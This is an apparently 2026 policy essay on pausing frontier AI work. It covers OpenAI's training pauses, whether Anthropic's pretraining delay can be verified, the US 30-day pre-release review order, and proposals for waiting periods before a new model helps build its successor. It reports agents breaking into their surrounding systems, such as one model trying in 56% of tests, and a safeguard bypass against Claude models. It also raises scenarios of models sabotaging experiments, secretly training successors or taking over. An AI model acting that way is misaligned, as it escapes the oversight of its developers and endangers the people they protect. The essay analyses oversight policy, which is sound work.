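OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes data on what researchers did when they could not use Astra. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the company's allocation of processors to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. But its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

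The broader stop in July had a much larger effect. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, and the computing used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

Whether the August substitution matters depends on what the stop was for. If OpenAI wanted to keep Astra out of insecure research systems, training other models in the meantime did not undermine that goal. But a pause meant to give society more time to adapt would achieve much less if the same processors were immediately used for another advanced model. A company that announces a pause should therefore report both which model it affected and how much computing it stopped in total.

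Developers could plan for this beforehand. Alaga and Schuett cite earlier advice that companies should decide how to use the computing power a pause would free, and avoid promising release dates that a pause might force them to miss. Developers could reserve that computing power for safety research. OpenAI did something similar when it moved safety and alignment work into its more secure systems first, although it did not reserve all the spare capacity for that work.

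### Whether outsiders can believe a pause

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its pretraining delay had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see the training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough. The same problem applies to OpenAI's pauses and would have applied to the six-month pause requested in 2023.

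A company can therefore announce a delay that would have happened anyway because its data or computers were not ready. Even if the delay is genuine, the company can choose an exit condition it is sure to meet. The announcements may still be true, but outsiders should look for evidence that would be hard for the company to fake.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is the best such evidence. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It listed this among the risks to its business. A false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing does not establish the exact dates or show that Anthropic had no other reason to wait.

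A delay is also more believable when it costs the company money. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic kept launching products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. Both points can be true, because postponing pretraining costs a company little until the finished model would have gone on sale, but the company may later fall behind. Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

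OpenAI says that its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing for its investigation of the July incident cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, though it excludes the research that did not happen. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to verify because customers can see whether a product is on sale, but they cannot tell whether the model was unsafe, disappointing or both.

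Tech Trenches also suspects a commercial motive, because warnings about AI have repeatedly come within days of a product launch or a financing event. This argument is weak, since large AI companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any announcement would fall near a launch or a financing event. The blog says it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

Outside evaluators could resolve much of the doubt. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redaction is probably unavoidable, because companies have legitimate secrets.

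An evaluator could verify a pause without revealing any of those secrets. Anthropic could show METR the original schedule and the records of its computing clusters. METR could then state publicly whether pretraining had been due in November, whether it had started before January and who had approved the start. This would establish that the pause had happened, though not that the model was safe. Anthropic has already begun to work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants them to have the same kind of access as employees, so this should add little to their work.

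### Designing the restart

Most discussion of AI pauses concerns how to stop. Perez examined forty laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop an AI system, and none fully explained when it could operate again, how different parties should coordinate a stop, or what they should preserve. Developers who restart an agent without records of what it did may never find out why it did so.

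Perez gives one example of a structured restart. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It trained a filter to block the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

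This restart was fairly easy to design because the government had objected to a particular fault. When an agent exceeds its limits, however, the cause may lie in its training, its instructions, the barriers around it or the monitoring that should have caught it. Fixing only the route the agent used may leave others open.

When OpenAI restarted in August, it began with smaller runs under stricter controls and checked them for bad behaviour before starting the large one, so any problem would probably have occurred on a smaller scale. But OpenAI defined many of its new security requirements during the pause, so the people who wanted to resume were also setting the conditions for resuming.

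This was hard to avoid in July, when the incident had just revealed weaknesses that the company had not known about. By September, OpenAI had two months' experience and could have published a more precise exit condition than its own confidence. One of its existing tests gave models extremely difficult tasks and measured how often they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI could have set a maximum rate of such attempts for any model it wanted to train further and let outsiders run the tests.

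A low rate would not have been enough. OpenAI reported Astra's result on 1 September and began its September pause less than three weeks later, although the agent in that incident may have been a different model. A restart plan should therefore also require working barriers and monitoring, and specify which work stops again if any of them fails.

Anthropic can still do better before its January decision. It could publish the security and alignment conditions for pretraining and have METR check them before the run begins. If it waits until training has started to explain why it was satisfied, outsiders will again have only the company's word for it.

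## The thirty-day government review of AI models in the United States

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to stop and restart work, but the US government also wanted to examine their models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to give federal agencies their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to others. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives no agency the power to stop a release.

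The order was largely a response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic revealed in April. It had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic let only a limited group of organisations use it. The Trump administration had scrapped President Biden's order on AI safety on its first day in office, but now it wanted early access to such models.

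### From 90 days to 30

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models for testing before and after release. In early May 2026, Google and Microsoft also agreed to give early access to NIST's small testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days.

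The administration wanted more thorough tests. A former official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier tests, and that agencies now felt ready to examine a model by themselves. Some officials had even spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but by May the plan was voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published a draft that offered agencies up to 90 days with a model and ruled out compulsory licences.

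Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, reported for CNN that some of the companies preferred a much shorter period, such as 14 days. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, however, broadly supported the original order. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, also urged him to sign it.

Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due. He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it could have been "a blocker" in the race with China. His former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, had reportedly warned him that reviews would slow American companies and might one day become compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also phoned to object. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* includes denials from Musk and from Zuckerberg's company, Meta, who both said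 the conversations took place only after Trump had decided.

Twelve days later Trump signed the order "with one change", according to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Apart from the change from 90 days to 30, the draft and the signed order are almost identical. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports a claim that Sacks also secured the ban on compulsory licensing, but the draft that Trump refused to sign already contained it.

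The 30-day period seems to have been a compromise rather than an estimate of the time needed. Sacks defended it in a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), calling the change "a game changer" because laboratories could fit a 30-day review into their other preparations without delaying a release. He added that lawyers had assured him these were calendar days, not business days.

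### What the order asks for

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets developers provide access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before its planned release "to other trusted partners".

Thirty days is a maximum because of the words "up to", so a company that gave the government only three days would still be taking part. The period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which are organisations that get early access so they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. This may be well before the public receives the model, although many news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release.

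The order sets out the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how capable models are at cyber operations, and a threshold for the review.
2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
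3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model, under rules that protect its secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The order does not define the threshold. Sacks said officials had agreed that it should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, not to every new version of an existing model, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. This would keep the number of reviews manageable. But several small updates can add up to a large change, and under Sacks's reading a developer might never have to submit any of them.

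The order does not mention CAISI, the office with the testing agreements. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the NSA has the deciding role. The tests are also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that often escapes its developer's control, would not qualify for review unless it was also unusually good at hacking.

The order includes no criteria for choosing trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). The government can therefore influence which companies get a powerful product before their competitors without explaining its choices.

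### If the tests reveal a serious problem

The day before the planned signing in May, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft order deferred the question of what to do about a dangerous model. The signed order also leaves that question open. The accounting firm EY expects officials to raise concerns confidentially with the developer or to use the review period to prepare the government's own operations.

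The developer may ignore those concerns. The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the government gained no power to block a release. When the 30 days run out, the developer can go ahead, much as a drug company can start a trial, except that the FDA can order a hold on the trial before then.

The government can still put pressure on companies in other ways. In June, for example, its order led Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme. A company might cooperate to avoid an order, or it might decline to take part because its test results could prompt one.

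### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August the White House said it was final, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

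It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, since they might show attackers which methods the NSA considers most dangerous. It is much harder to justify hiding how many days a company must allow or how officials choose trusted partners. A few days before the framework was finished, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the exact review process and whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions. Publishing the framework would have answered at least the question about the process.

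Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days. The next resigned after a few months, and in November the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

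The office has continued to do some work with the NSA. On 16 October, the two agencies and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The practices include expecting agents to find gaps in a company's controls and building ways to shut the agents down quickly. An agent can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and the 30-day review largely misses that period.

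The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body to cover companies that make the most advanced models, but that the plan has stalled.

### Testing the model and preparing its targets

The order has two purposes, which need different amounts of time. One is to test the model, so that officials know what it can do and the developer can correct faults or add safeguards. The other is to give banks, hospitals and other likely targets time to fix weaknesses before criminals have a similar tool.

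Thirty days seems a reasonable length for testing. If the NSA has its tests ready when the model arrives, it can probably run them in days and spend the remaining weeks on attacks that need human skill. The main difficulty is that if testers find a fault in the fourth week, the developer has little time to correct it and none for a second round of tests, unless it postpones the release. If the review is fitted into other preparations, as Sacks suggested, the developer may also still be changing the model, so customers may get a different version from the one the NSA tested.

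Preparation usually takes longer because it depends on many more people. Someone must use the model to find a flaw, the software's maker must write and test a fix, and every organisation that uses the software must then install it. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which probably have few security staff.

A hypothetical example shows why there is no single answer to whether the review should last 14, 30 or 90 days. Suppose repairs are available on the first day, and a large bank fixes half of its remaining vulnerable computers every week, while a group of small hospitals takes 30 days to fix half of theirs.

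| Time to prepare | Bank's computers still vulnerable | Hospitals' computers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% | 72% |
| 30 days | 5% | 50% |
| 90 days | Under 0.1% | 13% |

For the bank, 30 days is nearly enough and another 60 would add little. Half of the hospitals' vulnerable computers would still be exposed after 30 days. These figures are probably too optimistic, because real organisations would progress less smoothly and some repairs would not be ready on the first day.

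The order's wording makes the problem worse. The government's review comes before the trusted partners get the model, so if officials use all 30 days, a hospital or bank cannot start testing its systems with the model until the review ends. The order does not specify how long the partners then have before the public release. The 90-day draft had the same wording and could have kept them waiting 60 days longer. In this respect the shorter review was better for private defenders, although the people who lobbied for it were mainly concerned about delays to releases.

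Officials can shorten this wait by sharing what they learn. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. If the NSA finds a flaw in the first week, the software maker could therefore learn of it long before the 30 days end. But the clearinghouse needs staff, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the next budget.

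Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests that 30 days is too short to prepare. On the day Trump signed the order, more than a month after the first organisations received the model, Anthropic was still widening access from about 50 organisations to 200. This is a single case, and the company chose the schedule. It would make more sense to let trusted partners start at the same time as the government, and to end their head start when they have repaired an agreed share of the most important systems. This would help only until another developer released a model with similar abilities.

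### Objections and replies

The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks. Some risks appear only when people use a model in ways its testers did not anticipate. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that tests have often checked only an agent's final result. An agent that books the right flight may have made a serious mistake in the process. A longer review would give testers time to examine more of the steps an agent takes, but a few experts would still find less in 90 days than millions of users would in a week. The better remedy is to keep testing after release. NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic allowed this, but the order does not mention it.

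Another gap is that the review is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can stay out. Supporters of the voluntary design reply that compulsory approval has its own dangers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks testing is sensible but worries that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. "An opaque procedure allows for that possibility," he said in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. His worry is plausible, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two disagreed over military uses of its models.

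Even the voluntary scheme is open to some of this abuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that because the criteria are classified, the government could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. thezvi reports that the commentators Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who often disagree about AI policy, agreed that this arrangement was probably worse than nothing. That seems too harsh for a scheme that companies can leave, though it would be fair if officials began to punish companies for leaving.

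Trump himself objected that a review could make the United States lose its lead over China. A Chinese company does not have to wait for the NSA, and in a close race a delay of 90 days could matter. But the objection is much weaker against a 30-day review if Sacks is right that the review fits into work the companies do anyway. It would then add almost no burden, and the companies would have little reason to refuse it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called even the abandoned 90-day version about as mild as a serious government response could be.

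Sacks was right that voluntary reviews would lead to calls for compulsory ones. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The agency would also check whether the model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model.

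However, the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The same default rule applied to new chemicals until 2016. Under this rule, the NSA's staffing would matter as much as its legal powers. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

The bill's prospects depend mostly on the president. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, thinks an AI law could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid being blocked. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for compulsory reviews, they would also need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

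## A waiting period before a new AI model helps to build the next

The US government's 30-day review takes place before an AI company gives a new model to outsiders. By then the company's own researchers may have used the model for months, partly to develop its successor. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule.

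The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in a federal law on frontier AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a conservative blog, summarises two of the others. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or testers they license would examine the model. The government could block its training and internal use as well as its sale. The remaining two principles would place outside evaluators inside each company and slow frontier development more generally.

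### The case for a wait

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, so each better model can help them build the next one faster. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

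Amodei does not think a model can yet build its successor without human involvement, but he thinks one may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Control rods absorb some of the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction, so the reactor can keep producing power without running out of control. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it influences the next one.

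In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He was worried by how fast AI had begun to advance and by the break-in at Hugging Face. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). At that stage he raised a speed limit on self-improvement as a possible subject for global talks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*), but by November he wanted Congress to impose one.

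In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. The answer matters because only the first reason depends on what other countries do. If Amodei would still refuse, an agreement with China would not settle his dispute with supporters of a moratorium.

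Anthropic's own rule covers the first 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). During that time, the company will not use the model for research that aims to make future models more capable, though work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Lotz reports that Amodei described the rule as experimental. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, and Amodei thinks even a short wait will stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

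The wording is somewhat ambiguous. If "the frontier" means the most capable model in the industry, a company in second place might never have to wait.

### How much time a wait would buy

A simple calculation shows why a short wait might matter. Suppose a company always uses its latest model to build the next one and does nothing else while it waits. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Time to build a model | Cycle with a 14-day wait | Cycle with a 60-day wait | Cycle with a 90-day wait |
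|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 74 days (23% longer) | 120 days (2 times as long) | 150 days (2.5 times as long) |
| 10 days | 24 days (2.4 times as long) | 70 days (7 times as long) | 100 days (10 times as long) |

On these assumptions, the wait is like a control rod in that it slows a company most when AI has made building fastest, and it limits how many models the company can finish in a year. Even if building took no time, a company that waited 60 days for each model could finish only about six a year. With a 14-day wait, it could finish 26.

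Real companies would keep working during the wait, however. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the resulting delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

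Suppose each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, they use the old model and get as much done as they would have in 50 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 10 days. Ten such waits would add up to a delay of 100 days, while the first calculation would give 600.

But the loss grows if models arrive more quickly. If a company had a new model ready every ten days, a 60-day wait could leave its researchers using one six generations old. At 20% per generation, they would be working at about a third of the speed the newest model allowed. A wait therefore still has some of the effect the table suggests, but only once progress has become very fast.

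Gould and Bostock's figures depend on the assumption that companies would respond to the rule by continuing research with the older model. They also depend on the assumptions in the forecasting model, which describes how AI research accelerates as AI does more of the work. Gould and Bostock presumably used the version that Lifland and colleagues published three weeks earlier. In that version, AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret the results) improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In a normal distribution, that is the distance between the middle of a group and its best member in about 700. That version also has computing power growing on a fixed schedule, regardless of AI progress.

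ronbodkin (2026) worked with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to build a variant of the forecasting model. In *AI Takeoff*, he divides research taste into two skills. The first is telling which small experiments will also work on a large scale, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The second is telling whether a better score reflects real value. He thinks AI will improve much more slowly at the second, because researchers find it hard to measure and have to test it in the real world.

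When he lets the second ability improve as fast as the first, AI that outperforms the top human experts arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. When he slows that improvement from 3 standard deviations a year to 0.5, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, nearly five times the delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait.

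The 126 days should therefore not be taken literally. The underlying point is more reliable because it assumes only that the previous model is nearly as useful as the new one. A 60-day wait alone would probably add months of delay, not Amodei's extra year or two. He has not claimed that it would provide that much, since it is one of five measures, but the other four would have to produce most of the slowdown.

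The wait also gives researchers the full 60 days to examine the new model, even if work elsewhere in the company continues. If the model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to sabotage experiments, they may find it before the model has written any of the code that trains its successor. Catching such a fault in time would be worth far more than the four months of delay.

### Anna Wang's design

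Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they can train any of them further. Training therefore has no single obvious end date, and a rule that starts the waiting period "after training" is likely to cause disputes about when training ended.

Anna Wang dealt with this problem in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published 19 days before Amodei's essay. In her design, the waiting period starts when the company files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, which it does not reveal. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the auditor can later check whether the model in use is the one the company registered.

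The company may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing until the set number of days has passed. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which prevents one kind of research but lets employees use the new model for other work.

The company may keep training the checkpoint while it waits. Suppose the wait is ten days, and the company files one checkpoint on 1 March and an improved version on 6 March. It can start using the first on 11 March and the second on 16 March. Employees therefore always work with a version that is at least ten days old.

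Wang considered blocking further training as well but decided against it for two reasons. Companies would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission stopped their training. They would also keep inventing better training methods during the wait and then apply them all at once, which would cause a sudden jump in capability. The second reason resembles the worry about compute overhang, in which unused computing power accumulates during a pause.

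Wang's rule for deciding which models must wait is particularly good because it counts small updates together. A family of models comes under the rule as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so the company must compare each update with the same older model. The government's 30-day review may lack this protection. Wang would exempt models below a minimum level of capability and penalise a company that wrongly claimed a model did not need to wait.

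She also makes an exception for emergencies. If a dangerous model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained another that could counter it, the auditor may release that checkpoint early, for that incident only. A legislature or standards body must then confirm or revoke the decision. These limits would make it hard for a company to use the exception for ordinary research.

Wang would begin with a ten-day wait and might raise it to 90 days because more capable models are starting to show problems that take time to appear. These can arise when many agents work together, or when one agent works on a long task or remembers earlier work. With a 14-day wait, testers can watch an agent complete a two-week task only once.

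The fingerprint shows which model the company registered and when, but not how well anyone tested it. It also cannot reveal a checkpoint that the company used without registering, so the auditor would need to see what is running on the company's computers.

If a wait is only a fixed number of days, the model can go into use when they run out, even if testers find a serious fault on the last day. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend Amodei's 60 to 90 days. This power would work much like the FDA's clinical hold, and without it the tests would produce little more than advice.

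### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project had suggested a longer version of the same rule in August. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, which staff wrote in about a week, after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, sets out four tentative options for the US government. The third would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it some months earlier, perhaps nine.

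| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own rule | Wang's design | AI Futures Project's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days | 14 days | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | About nine months |
| When the clock starts | After training | After training | When the company files the fingerprint | After training |
| What must wait | Using the model to improve later ones | Research to make future models more capable | All internal use except safety testing | All AI research and development, ideally with exceptions for safety |

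With a lag of nine months, the public would probably have a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build others. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help society respond in time. The lag would also delay when a model becomes able to secretly train its successor to share its goals. Because the lag slows progress more when progress is fast, it would make little difference if AI does not rapidly improve itself, so people who doubt that it will have less reason to object.

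The AI Futures Project's first option is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap while officials prepare one of the other options. Companies could weaken it by generating training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

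The second option is to set two quotas for how a company uses its computing power. It might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers, which would let it keep earning money, and at least 25% for safety research. It could use the remaining 5% to make its models more capable. The company would also have to agree not to train on its customers' data or buy data generated by AI, to stop it from using its customers for research.

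A company that had to wait 60 days could move its computing power to other models, as OpenAI did in August. A quota would instead require it to do less research in total, whichever models it used.

The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit, such as 1% a month. The AI Futures Project derives this number from an example in which AI, at full speed, would need 18 months to get from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. The example assumes a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Good regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing the 40% among three companies over the 18 months gives each a limit of roughly 1% per month.

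The group acknowledges that a 1% limit is far laxer than those in other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Risk also accumulates under a monthly limit. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the total risk would reach about 42% after 18 months and about 60% after 30. A slower transition could then be more dangerous overall, so regulators would need to lower the monthly limit if they made the process longer.

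The AI Futures Project still thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be the best of the four. Quotas and lags add most of their extra time while models are relatively weak, although a lag does better than quotas at higher capability levels. The group would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI could help with safety research. A ceiling would also reward companies for choosing safer methods, even inefficient ones, whereas a company that has to wait 60 days gains nothing by making its model safer.

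But the ceiling depends on risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to make well. METR's existing reports on the leading companies do not quantify the risk. Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates. A waiting period is cruder, but an auditor can verify it by counting the days.

OpenAI proposed something closer to a stage gate on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's leaders argued that society should limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed human intelligence, and that developers should have safeguards in place before crossing each of a series of thresholds. Such thresholds are more clearly tied to danger than a number of days is. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that OpenAI gave no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so nobody could apply the proposal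 yet.

### Separating safety work from capability work

Anthropic has good reason to exempt safety work from its 14-day rule, because researchers may need to use a new model to test it, find its faults and build the monitoring that will contain it. If they had to use older models for this work, the wait would slow down the safety researchers it was meant to help.

The same project often improves both safety and capability. A model that follows instructions more accurately, for example, is easier to control and also more useful. The AI Futures Project expects that most research will be a mixture of the two, and that a regulator will struggle to tell them apart because it knows less about the research than the company does. Anthropic currently decides for itself which of its research counts as safety work.

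One possible solution is the AI Futures Project's scheme, which would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from the computing power they set aside for safety. A company could still use that computing power for capability research, but it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its rivals. Some code would have to stay secret, because otherwise researchers would avoid experiments on the company's most advanced systems, which most need study. The group would therefore start with a quota of about 5% and raise it only if the work seemed to help safety more than capability.

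The government could apply this to a waiting period by allowing safety research with a new model only if the company published the results. Wang's approach of exempting only testing is simpler, and would probably cause fewer disputes, because testing a model is easier to recognise than research that uses the model to make AI safer. But it also rules out some valuable safety research during the wait, which seems acceptable for ten days but would be a serious drawback over nine months.

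The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its nine-month lag, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Dropping the exemption for monitoring seems unwise, because a company would then have to monitor its newest model with one nine months older and might miss things that a newer model would catch.

### Checking that companies wait

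Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches complains that the essay does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing the record. The blog also quotes Amodei's statement that nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies "as a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, but the statement applies to his company's experiment too.

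A usable record should be fairly easy to keep, because a new model runs on computers that the company controls. The company could log every job that uses the model, along with the team and purpose. An auditor could confirm from the log that nobody used the model too early, then inspect a sample of the jobs labelled as safety work. This would take more effort than verifying the delay to Anthropic's training run, which mostly requires checking one start date.

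The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice, and that AI could help them. A company may worry that an outside auditor will carry its secrets to a rival. It can shut down an AI auditor and erase its memory once the work is finished. (An auditor built on a rival's model, or on the model it is supposed to check, would raise other problems.)

Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have done good by letting human evaluators in, but have given them less than the "employee-like access" to which Anthropic and OpenAI committed, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. He also has doubts about Amodei's principle of testing and auditing, because the major companies already test their models and a law would add little unless a bad result had consequences.

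This doubt applies less to a waiting period than to most audits, because an early start is a clear violation and no one has to judge how dangerous the model is. But Congress would still have to set a penalty large enough to matter to a company racing its rivals. Tech Trenches noted that the speed limit did not yet have a bill, a sponsor or a schedule of fines.

### The power of the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He thinks the whole plan would fail if the regulator did.

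This objection is stronger against some of Amodei's principles than others. An agency that can block any model for posing an unacceptable risk has wide discretion, which it could use to punish a company the president disliked. A fixed wait gives officials much less discretion. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that a malicious government could abuse a risk ceiling more easily than limits on computing power, which would apply equally to every frontier company. Officials could still abuse a waiting period, mainly by extending it or by choosing which models must wait. Congress could require them to give written reasons for every extension within a fixed time, as the FDA must for a clinical hold.

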